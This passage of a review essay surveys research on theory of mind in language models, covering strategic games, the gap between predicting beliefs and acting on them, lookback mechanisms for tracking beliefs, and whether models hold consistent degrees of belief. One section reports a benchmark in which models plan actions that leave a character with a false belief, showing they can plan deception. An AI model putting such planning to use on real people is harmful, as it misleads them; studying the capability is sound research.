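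The two simpler rules make different predictions if the game opens differently. Suppose she works in the first round and the employer doesn't inspect, then she shirks in the second and he inspects. She has earned nothing from either action, so reward learning values both at 17.5 and favours neither. Opponent tracking raises p to 0.65 after the first round and lowers it to 0.455 after the second. It gives the latest round more weight, so it favours working.

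Another parameter lets a player sometimes choose the worse action. For each group, the researchers fitted every rule to the group's choices and estimated how well it would predict further choices. They also included a rule without learning, in which each player works at a fixed rate. The rule that fits best is the best predictor of these four, but the players may not have carried out its calculations, since a quite different procedure could produce similar choices. To check each winning rule, the researchers used it to simulate players and compared how often the simulated and real players worked, changed their choice and won.

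### Better payoffs without better predictions

Sohail and colleagues tested three of the models with two prompts. The first asked only for a choice. The second asked the model to predict the employer's move, and the choice was the best reply to that prediction. They tested GPT-5 with only the first prompt because it already reasons before answering.

| Group | Rounds won | Rounds with a changed choice | Best-fitting rule |
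|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54.5% | 46% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 53.3% | 53% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.1% | 4% | Reward learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 55.6% | 70% | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 35.9% | 0.4% | Reward learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 50.2% | 39% | Opponent tracking |
| Gemini | 28.4% | – | None beat a fixed rate |
| Gemini, predicting first | 44.8% | 22% | Influence play |

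GPT-5 won about 80 of the 150 rounds, and people won about 82. Their payoffs did not differ significantly, and neither did much better than choosing by coin flip, which would win 75 rounds on average.

Predicting first helped the other three models, and Sohail and colleagues attribute this to better reasoning about the opponent. That explanation fits GPT-4.1, which predicted the employer's moves significantly better than chance. But DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse. DeepSeek's payoffs rose because predicting first broke its habit of shirking. With the plain prompt it had worked in only 1.4% of rounds, and an employer that tracks its opponent soon learns to inspect someone who always shirks. Random predictions would have helped DeepSeek just as much.

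Gemini's result also shows that a best fit is weak evidence of how a model chooses. Influence play, the rule that involves the most mind-reading, fitted Gemini's choices best when Gemini predicted first, even though its predictions of the employer were less accurate than a coin flip. Gemini may have misjudged its influence on the employer, or it may have followed some pattern in the recent rounds that influence play happens to match. The reward-learning fits for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 are even weaker evidence. In simulations of DeepSeek's best-fitting rule, the players worked in 66% of rounds. GPT-5 did better on this check. Its simulated players worked and won about as often as the real agents, but they changed their choice less often.

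Among the eight groups, those that changed their choice more often tended to earn more. *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage* (Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues, 2026), which used the same game, treats alternating between working and shirking as a marker of theory of mind. The influence player in the example above shirked after working because she expected the employer to relax. But someone who alternated out of habit would make the same choices without considering the employer, so the sceptic's objection about rules of behaviour applies here too.

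An experiment on people suggests a way to tell whether a player is anticipating its opponent or following a fixed habit. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had people play repeated games against algorithms that modelled their opponents' beliefs. The participants beat the sophisticated algorithms when they thought they were playing against each other, but lost when they thought they were gambling as in a casino. A fixed habit of alternating should have done equally well in both cases. If a language model also played worse when its opponent was described as a slot machine, that would be some evidence that it had been treating the opponent as someone with expectations.

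### Rock-paper-scissors against deeper opponents

In the other game, players earned one point for a win, lost one for a loss and got nothing for a tie. The models chose among the letters J, Q and Z instead of the usual words, because language models favour some of those words over others. Each person played 40 rounds against each of three algorithms, at levels 0, 1 and 2, while each agent faced only one algorithm.

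Suppose Anna and her opponent have both mostly played rock. A level-0 opponent tends to repeat its own moves, so Anna should play paper. A level-1 opponent expects Anna to repeat hers and plays paper, so she should play scissors. A level-2 opponent expects her to play paper against its rock, so it plays scissors and she should play rock. Her best move is always one level deeper than the opponent's, but going deeper than that can lose. For example, scissors beats the level-1 opponent's paper but loses to the level-0 opponent's rock, so she has to find out her opponent's level.

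GPT-5 earned more than people did against all three opponents, and its average score per round rose by about 0.06 points with each extra level. People's scores fell by 0.03 points per level and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict first made its scores fall less steeply but did not significantly change its overall score.

Sohail and colleagues also used a model that estimates, round by round, the level a player believes the opponent is playing at. By its estimates, GPT-5 usually played one level above each opponent, while people did so clearly only against the level-0 opponent. But the researchers excluded the 45.4% of rounds that showed no dominant belief about the opponent's level. Players who adapted correctly more often did not score significantly higher in any group, which weakens the case that such adaptation explains GPT-5's lead.

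GPT-5 also played under easier conditions than people did. Its prompt listed the last ten rounds and it had no time limit, whereas people had to remember earlier rounds and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same list would have made the comparison stronger.

### Knowing what others believe and using it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in a position paper, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, that existing tests measure the wrong thing. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do or think, from functional theory of mind, the ability to act well on those predictions. When they had language models play simple games with very simple partners, they found that models could do well on either one and badly on the other.

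Suppose an employer inspects in every round. An employee who always predicts an inspection but still shirks has literal theory of mind without the functional kind. A reward learner, by contrast, will soon settle on working because working earns more reward. It then acts as a good mind-reader would, although it predicts nothing about the employer. Riemer and colleagues are right that a correct prediction does not guarantee a sensible action, but a test of actions alone would not distinguish mind-reading from successful play without it. Better tests measure both predictions and actions on the same task.

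*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 300 tasks in which two or more agents, usually three, act in a shared environment. On the hard tasks, seven leading models averaged 45% on questions about beliefs, but none of them completed any task in all three runs. Even in single runs, Gemini-Pro scored 63.3% on the questions but only 6.7% on the tasks.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap and takes it as a sign that models do not reason in a self-consistent way. A less damaging explanation for at least part of the gap is that completing a task takes planning as well as mind-reading, and a single mistake can spoil the plan. A beginner at chess may see what her opponent is threatening and still not find a defence.

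### Giving someone a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can plan actions that give a character a particular belief, without talking to her. In one task, the model must get Olivia to the cafeteria and a laptop to reception, while leaving her with the belief that the laptop is in the break room. The model can succeed by bringing Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending her to the cafeteria, and only then moving the laptop to reception, so that she doesn't see it move.

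Each goal also has a question-and-answer version. The researchers generate a story in which the goal is met, then ask the model where everything is and where the characters think it is. A model passes only if it gets every question right. The table covers the 440 tasks that involve a false belief.

| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
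| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| People | about 55% | not tested |

Of these four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions and the worst at acting, as one would expect from Riemer and colleagues' work. GPT-5 did about equally well at answering and acting, but often succeeded at them on different tasks. It achieved the goal in 82% of the tasks whose questions it answered correctly, and in 73% of those whose questions it got wrong. If GPT-5 used the same grasp of Olivia's beliefs both to answer and to act, one would expect a larger difference, although random errors in either version would reduce it. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at problems that call for action.

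The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and believe only what they have seen. A planner could therefore succeed by recording where each character last saw each object and choosing moves that produce the required record. It is hard to say what more tracking Olivia's beliefs would involve in such a simple world. But the models' results varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a wedding reception, even though the goals had the same structure. This suggests that the models relied partly on the wording.

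The human score is not directly comparable with the models' scores. The 40 participants first had to pass two practice tasks, and they dragged people and objects around a screen because participants in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text. Slater and colleagues assigned the models their goals, so the results show that some models can plan to deceive someone, but not whether they would choose to.

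### Choosing the same word without talking

Two people who want to meet in a city but can't contact each other may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. Such a choice is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) makes the obvious choice depend on what each player knows about the other. In one of its ten scenarios, one copy of a model plays a tailor and another plays a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win only if they pick the same word.

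If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, they should both pick "stitches", which suits both. A model can get this right just by comparing the meanings of the words. In the asymmetric version, the tailor knows the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's profession. The tailor should realise that the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring, and the surgeon knows that the other player has been told about her, so both should choose "scalpel". If neither knows anything about the other, the researchers expect them to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

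Of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected match almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the others did so in only about 20–30% of the asymmetric games, usually because the tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches". Two players choosing at random would both choose "scalpel" about 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost always failed unless the prompt told them to think about what the other player knew. Even with that prompt, they usually matched in only 10–30% of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it. The usual mistake was for a player to choose a word from its own profession, which the other player didn't know.

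Some of these failures may reflect which answer the researchers counted as right. "Stitches" goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", so two players who knew nothing about each other might reasonably settle on it as the word that links the list. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested human players, so we don't know whether people would choose "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the scenarios.

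Rocca and colleagues also looked at the reasoning that the models wrote before choosing. In many of the failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew but still did not coordinate. This looks like the knowing-doing gap within a single answer. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the reasoning, and the researchers have not yet formally checked its judgements against people's. A player can also reason correctly and fail because its partner reasoned incorrectly. When players succeeded, their written reasoning may not have led to their choices.

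## How a model keeps track of what a character believes

A model could reach a right answer about a belief, or a good move in a game, in many ways. To find out which one it uses, researchers have to examine the numbers it computes while processing a story. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) did this with three open-weight models and very simple stories.

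In one story, Bob and Carla are working in a restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the right answer is "beer". For the cup, the right answer is "unknown", because nothing in the story shows that Bob saw Carla fill it.

### From the story to the answer

A language model processes text in layers. For every word, each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's lists for that word and the words before it. Attention is the part of a layer that draws on the earlier words. It computes a kind of search term from the current word's list and a label from each earlier word's list, then copies information mainly from the words whose labels best match the search term.

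Prakash and colleagues propose that the model answers the question about Bob and the bottle in four steps. The layer numbers are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the numbers for "Bob" and "bottle" include tags that mark them as the first character and the first object. "Carla" and "cup" have tags for second place. The tags record only the order of appearance, so they would be the same if Bob were called David.

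2. In layers 33 to 38, the numbers for "beer" include copies of Bob's tag and the bottle's tag, along with beer's own tag as the first drink. This binds the character, the object and its contents together.

3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle again, and by layer 34 copies of their tags have reached the end of the prompt, where the answer will begin. Attention matches them with the copies at "beer" and retrieves the tag "first drink", but not yet the word.

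4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention matches "first drink" with the same tag at "beer" and retrieves the word itself, which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call the matching in steps 3 and 4 a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. One copy stays beside other information that may be useful later, and the second goes to the place where the model will need that other information. By matching the two copies, the model retrieves what is stored beside the first. The researchers suggest that models learn to do this because a story comes before the questions about it, and labelling the story's contents is easier than working out the answer to every question that might follow.

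### Copying activity from one story into another

To test this hypothesis, the researchers ran the model on one story, copied some of the numbers it had computed, and used them to replace the corresponding numbers during a run on another story. If the hypothesis is right about what those numbers represent, the model's answer should change as predicted.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, the answer is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the numbers at the end of the prompt from the run on the tea story into the run on the original. If those numbers already contained the name of the drink, the answer should change to "tea". If they contained only the tag "first drink", the model should then retrieve the first drink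 of the original story and answer "beer".

Both results occurred at the layers where the hypothesis predicts them. When the researchers copied numbers from after layer 56, the answer became "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied numbers from layers 34 to 52, it consistently became "beer". The "beer" result is the most persuasive in the study because "beer" is the wrong answer for both stories, and a model that simply carried the name of a drink forward would not be expected to produce it.

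Another intervention tested the binding with two stories that had the same names, containers and drinks but put the sentences about Bob and Carla in the opposite order. The researchers copied the numbers at "beer" in one story to "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". The words were identical, so only the tags should have differed. The answer about Carla's cup changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably when the researchers copied the numbers in layers 33 to 38.

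The hypothesis also correctly predicted when an intervention would fail. Changing the order tags at the characters and objects changed the model's answer only when the researchers kept the copies of those tags at the two drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each tag changed together and still matched, so the model retrieved the original drink.

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model had answered correctly without interference, so the results describe only how the models succeed. Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models and studied the only three that got more than 80% of the answers right both with and without sentences about who could see whom. The table compares these three with a smaller model.

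| Model | No mention of who sees whom | Story says who sees whom |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.2% | 31.0% |

The interventions gave the same pattern in all three. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this kind of experiment shows what contributes to an answer in a particular set-up but does not give a complete account of how the model works. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats their advice.

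### When one character can see the other

The mechanism described so far finds what a character put into a container. This is much like the shortcut "where John put the cat", which gives the wrong answer when John watches Mark move the cat. A mechanism for mind-reading also has to account for what characters learn from each other.

In some of the stories, two more sentences state that Bob can observe Carla's actions and that Carla cannot observe Bob's, so Bob now believes that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model forms another tag at the sentence about Bob watching Carla, keeps one copy there and sends another to the words of the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and uses it to answer the question about Bob.

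They tested this on stories in which the character in the question could not see the other character. They copied in numbers from stories in which the character could, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing only the numbers at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced together. This is what one would expect if the model was matching two copies in those layers, since the copies would no longer match if only one were changed.

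The researchers think the match probably retrieves Carla's order tag, which would lead the model to the drink bound to her. Their intervention worked less often when they kept information in earlier sentences from reaching the sentence about visibility. This result fits their explanation, which they call speculative.

### What the stories leave out

The prompt for every story includes the rules that characters form beliefs only through what they do or can observe, and that the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container. A model could therefore answer correctly by following these instructions, without having learned for itself how seeing leads to believing.

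No one in these stories refills a container without another character's knowledge, so no character has a false belief. Bob either knows what is in the cup or has no belief about it. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of questions about what one character thinks another believes, counts a question as solvable by a shortcut if, among other things, the right answer is also what is actually true. By that standard, every question about these stories whose answer is a drink is solvable by a shortcut.

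The mechanism may also be limited to stories with few characters. When stories had three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could handle those that didn't mention who could see whom, but none could consistently handle those that did.

Prakash and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories that includes false beliefs. The model seemed to go through similar steps in similar layers. But the researchers could not repeat all their experiments on these stories, and the tags were in different parts of the lists of numbers than before. So we don't know whether the model has one mechanism for both collections or several that work in the same way.

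*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies a case that the restaurant stories omit, where a belief differs from the facts. A typical item reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The study used smaller models, mostly with 7 or 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

They located the part of the model's activity that determines what colour it says Anna believes the cup to be. Changing this part altered answers about the cup's real colour almost as effectively, so it seems to hold a colour without determining whether that colour is believed or real. A different part, at the end of the question, selects between Anna's belief and reality. When the researchers copied this part from a sentence about someone's belief about another object, the model always switched from the cup's real colour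 to the colour Anna believed it to be, and never gave the other object's colour. When they removed this part from a model called OLMo-2, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96% to zero.

Steele and colleagues also used items in which the model has to infer a character's belief from what she saw. Changing which of two painters she had watched changed the answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. They think the model uses the lookback to work out such beliefs, but they did not trace that step inside the model.

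### Damaging a few parameters

Another method is to damage a model and see which abilities get worse. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each parameter affected a model's performance on false-belief stories and their controls. They replaced the most sensitive parameters with an average value, except those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text. They changed at most 50 parameters per million, then tested the models on Kosinski's stories.

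Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect. But Wu and colleagues tried several amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score most.

The damage also made most of the models worse at copying text and at a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, so it was not specific to reasoning about beliefs. Wu and colleagues trace these effects to rotary position embedding, a common way of encoding word positions in a model's attention calculations. Jamba doesn't use this method, and its score rose slightly after the same treatment, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

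The scores on false beliefs did not always fall, either. The version of Llama-3-8B trained to follow instructions improved from 87.5% to 96.0% on false beliefs about mislabelled containers, although its average over all the stories fell from 60.8% to 51.7%. Most of its losses were on control stories in which the character knew the truth. Damage to a dedicated ability to represent false beliefs should have lowered the scores on false beliefs instead.

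The two studies are compatible. A lookback needs attention to find the right earlier word, so anything that disrupts attention or its information about position should make lookbacks less reliable. Their compatibility doesn't confirm the lookback hypothesis, because many other ways of answering questions about the stories also depend on attention. The order tags also differ from position information, since "first character" stays the same however far apart the words are. We shouldn't expect the two methods to pick out the same parts of a model, because, as *Weight Patching* (2026) points out, activity in one part can matter for an ability that parameters elsewhere implement.

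### Tracking beliefs or keeping records

On the standard interpretation, mind-reading requires attributing attitudes and their contents, and understanding how attitudes relate to each other. The lookback experiments provide the best evidence that the model attributes contents. Researchers can make the model attribute to Carla, a character in the story, the belief that the cup contains beer by changing numbers inside the model while leaving the story's text the same.

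The evidence for attitudes is weaker because it can be read in two ways. The first is that the model represents what Bob believes, storing the drink together with Bob's tag and using information about what he can see to determine whether he knows about Carla's drink. The second is that the model stores records of who did what to which object, and these happen to be useful for questions about belief. The model could use the same records to answer "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which is not about anyone's mind. Earlier researchers had found similar tags in models matching objects with their properties, in sentences such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green."

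Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide further support for this second reading in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They compared beliefs with other contexts in which an object may differ from how it really is, such as paintings, dreams, films, the past and hypothetical situations. They trained an intervention to control a model's answers in one kind of context, then applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random intervention and 1 is the effect in the original context, its effect in the other contexts was between 0.71 and 0.89 in three small models, and belief did not stand out from the other kinds of context.

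However, a model can still represent beliefs with general machinery. Whether it does depends on how it uses the information. If Anna believes that a cup is blue and a painting shows it as blue, the model may store the colour in the same way both times. But Anna's belief, unlike the painting, helps to explain what she does.

The third condition therefore offers a way to decide between the readings. Prakash and colleagues asked only what characters believe, and Steele and colleagues say that their items on belief and reality do not test predictions of action. To test such predictions, researchers could ask the model which container Bob will reach for when he wants a drink. They would change his desire by editing the text and his belief by intervening on the model's activity.

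| | Bob wants beer | Bob wants coffee |
|---|---|---|
| He believes the bottle holds beer and the cup coffee | bottle | cup |
| He believes the bottle holds coffee and the cup beer | cup | bottle |

If the mechanism represents Bob's beliefs, the same intervention should change the model's prediction from "bottle" to "cup" when he wants beer and from "cup" to "bottle" when he wants coffee. It should not change the model's answer about what the bottle really contains or its prediction for Carla. If the intervention had these effects, the model's records would combine with desires as beliefs do, and it would be hard to say what was missing, though a sceptic could still call this record-keeping. That reading would be much more plausible if the intervention changed only what the model reports about Bob's belief.

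Without an intervention, accurate predictions of action would not show that a model keeps track of beliefs. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that predicts which of 24 places someone is heading for, using one component for the person's preferences and another for beliefs about which places are closed. A version without the belief component predicted destinations about as well, because people rarely believed more than a few places were closed. But researchers could not use that version to find out what someone would do if she believed a particular place was closed.

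There is some reason to expect that an intervention can change a model's reports without changing its predictions. In an experiment that did not involve belief, Steele and colleagues gave a small Qwen model a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Their intervention on the reported colour always changed the report but never changed the model's conclusion about who should get the object. A different intervention changed that conclusion every time. The separation was only partial in another model, Falcon3, where the intervention on the reported colour changed the conclusion in 49% of cases.

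A full test would also check whether the model represents Bob's desire. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found comparable activity encoding the next step in a programming task. When they copied that activity into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation in that language. But this was a step in the model's own task, and mind-reading would require the model to represent what Bob wants.

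## Predicting a model's decisions from a single inferred belief

Knowing that someone believes it will rain helps us predict that they will take an umbrella, move a party indoors and turn down a bet on sunshine. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether language models' answers can be predicted in the same way. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of many cases and checked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict the answers. They did not look at the models' internal activity.

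### Sixteen questions about one case

The study used 500 cases from each of three domains, and each case centers on one unknown fact. In the first domain, the model receives a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it receives a transcript of a Werewolf game, in which players have secret roles, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it receives the materials from a social-science experiment and must predict whether the average result was higher in one condition than in the other.

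One of the Werewolf games began with eight players, two of them werewolves. The werewolves have since killed a villager called Kai. The model is given what a player called Alex knows, and the questions are about another player, Jamie. Alex is the doctor, so both werewolves must be among the other six survivors. Based on these numbers alone, the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is 2/6, or 1/3.

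Three of the questions ask how likely it is that Jamie is a werewolf. The model answers one with a number, one with a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely", and one by choosing a range of probabilities. A fourth question asks whether it would vote to eliminate Jamie if this were the last vote of the game. The other twelve tell the model when to act, in three framings with four settings each. One framing gives a threshold, such as acting if the probability is at least 1/3. Another offers a bet that wins 2 points if Jamie is a werewolf and loses 1 if not. The third states how bad each kind of error is, for example that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm.

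These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who only wants the best average result. If p is the probability that Jamie is a werewolf, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. The thresholds for the other settings are 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder then suppose that behind a model's answers about Jamie there is a number z between 0 and 1. The model's stated probability should scatter around z, and a higher z should make the model more likely to act. Once z is fixed, the answers should have nothing further in common. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, the formula is

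logit P(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). α is a general leaning towards or against acting, and β sets how sharply the model responds to the gap between z and the threshold.

Suppose z is 0.6 for Jamie, the threshold τ is 1/3 and α is 0. The odds for z are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the odds for τ are 0.5, a ratio of 3. With β = 1, the odds of acting are 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. With β = 4, they are 3⁴ = 81 to 1, a probability of about 0.99. The table adds two other values of z.

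| z | Probability of acting, β = 1 | Probability of acting, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

A model with a high β nearly always acts when z is clearly above the threshold and nearly always refrains when z is clearly below it. A model with a low β has the same tendency but often does the opposite.

### How well one number predicts

For two tests, Smolin and Wilder fitted these parameters separately to each question, using four fifths of the cases and keeping the rest for testing. In one test they estimated z from a model's three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. In the other they estimated z from the decisions and predicted the three answers.

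They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of acting rose with z, but only weakly and noisily, whereas the strongest models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever z passed a threshold. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. It should have helped if, for example, the models' decisions drew on a partly different estimate from the one they reported.

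This result is less remarkable than it may look. The town's licensing classifier computes one score per application and compares it with a cut-off, so it would pass a test like this perfectly if someone recorded its decisions at several cut-offs. But the classifier could not read the description of a bet and work out which cut-off the bet implies.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the formula transfers. They fitted it to two of the framings, with one α and one β for both, and predicted decisions in the remaining one. They then fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, and finally changed framing and domain together. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and still explained about 60–80% of the variation. For weaker models, they became much less accurate. So an observer who has learned how a strong model decides about kidney patients can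 predict its votes in Werewolf, if she has also seen some of its other answers about the same game.

She may need only one of those answers, the model's stated probability. Suppose that all of a model's other answers together predict a decision with a concordance of 0.90, and the stated probability alone predicts it with 0.87. Chance is 0.50, so the stated probability recovers 0.37 of the 0.40 above chance, or about 93%. The measured share was over 90% for the best models, but stated probabilities predicted weak models' decisions much less well.

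Weak models also treated equivalent framings differently, often needing a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the corresponding threshold. Such a model might put a probability at 60% and still refuse a 2 to 1 bet that would win it 0.8 points on average. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models can still have degrees of belief, since z predicts their choices within each framing, but that they don't hold them as probabilities. The difference between framings largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

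Because the models were prompted to reason before answering, a strong model may write out an estimate of, say, 25% each time, compare it with the threshold and choose accordingly. Then z is the estimate the model tends to reach when it reads the case, and the model need not store an opinion about Jamie between questions. People also form many of their opinions only when someone asks.

### Belief as prediction

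Goldstein and Lederman (2025) defend interpretationism about language models. In the definition Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and is rational. This view is close to Dennett's intentional stance. If interpretationism is right, the experiment is direct evidence that strong models have beliefs about kidney patients, because having a belief is then nothing more than being predictable in this way. Smolin and Wilder take no position on interpretationism.

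The definition covers desires as well as beliefs, but the experiment mostly supplies the desires. A model told to act at a threshold of 20% needs only the desire to follow that instruction. This makes the test of belief cleaner, because we could explain away any odd choice if we were free to attribute any desire to the model. If a model's answer is that Jamie is probably a werewolf, but it votes to spare her, we could still attribute that belief to it by supposing that it likes Jamie. Goldstein and Lederman also propose a general account of what models want, in which an instance tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, and takes any further goals from its prompt.

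*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that explaining a model's outputs in terms of beliefs and intentions can be useful even if we could in principle explain every output in more detail by the model's calculations. The same is true of people, whose actions presumably have an explanation in terms of neurons.

It is harder to say how predictable a model's decisions must be for it to have beliefs. Among the nine models, predictability rises gradually with capability. An interpretationist can accept that some models are borderline, just as a woman with dementia may be a borderline case of believing that her husband is alive. But then whether a model with a concordance of 0.7 has beliefs is partly up to us to decide.

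### Belief as representation

Representationalists look for an inner state with the right content and causal role, not only a pattern in the outputs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine whether language models have inner representations and dispositions to act. They consider several theories of what makes a state represent something, and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. They also see an advantage over studying people, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

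Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions for counting a representation as a belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it fits with the system's other representations, so that a system which represents a claim as true represents its denial as false.
- Uniformity: the system represents truth in the same way across subjects.
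- Use: the representation guides what the system does.

A representation can meet these criteria to varying degrees, and none is enough by itself. For example, Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent, so we can't identify the one that matters by coherence alone.

The evidence differs between the conditions. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recount how Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the probe failed on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not in France", so it had not detected truth. Marks and Tegmark (2024) later found a more general pattern in larger models, and could make a model treat a true statement as false by altering that pattern. Bürger and colleagues think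 that models need two directions in their activity to represent truth, one of which depends on whether the sentence is negated. Goldstein and Levinstein judge the evidence that models use such representations to be unclear. The colour experiment by Steele and colleagues illustrates why, because changing what a small model reported about an object's colour did not change its conclusion about who should get the object.

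The experiment on z provides evidence mainly about use and coherence, and some about uniformity, since the formula transferred between medicine, a game and social science. But it shows these features in the model's behaviour, without identifying an inner state that has them.

### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede object that even a probe that works may not distinguish believing something from accepting it, a distinction they take from Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares his case, but refuse to lend him her car because she doesn't believe it. What she accepts guides her work, fits with other things she accepts and may well be true, so it could meet all the conditions above, and a probe could detect it in her brain without revealing that she didn't believe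 it.

They argue that belief responds to evidence and stays the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. To find out which a system has, researchers therefore have to change the stakes and the evidence separately and observe what it does. Current probes are too coarse for that.

Smolin and Wilder ran part of such a test, though they did not design it for this purpose. Their questions vary the stakes but not the evidence. If a model treated Jamie's guilt as settled whenever missing a werewolf carried a large penalty, its choices at different stakes would not fit a single z with the right thresholds. The strongest models' choices came close to fitting one, which looks more like belief than acceptance. But the stakes were points and imaginary penalties within a prompt, and a model that accepts whatever the game requires for one conversation might give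 the same answers.

An agent might also have different beliefs in different contexts. A manager, for example, might be sure at work that a project will succeed but doubt it at home. Philosophers call such beliefs fragmented. Friedman and Duede see no obvious way for a probe to discover this either. A behavioural test could, but it would need to compare behaviour across a wider range of settings than sixteen questions on a form provide.

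### When confidence does not guide action

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found much less agreement between what models report and what they do. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first experiment, they asked each model how likely various future events were, then gave it $100 and the odds from the forecasting site Metaculus and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the odds imply 40%, it should bet on the event. Each model bet on the side favoured by its own stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

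The models were not simply bad at betting. When the market put the probability of heads at 25% for a fair coin, all except Gemma, a small Google model, consistently bet on the right side. But an instruction to bet in line with its beliefs may lead a model to back the outcome it expects, even when the other side is the better bet. For example, a model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet against it if the market implies 80%. The coin test couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

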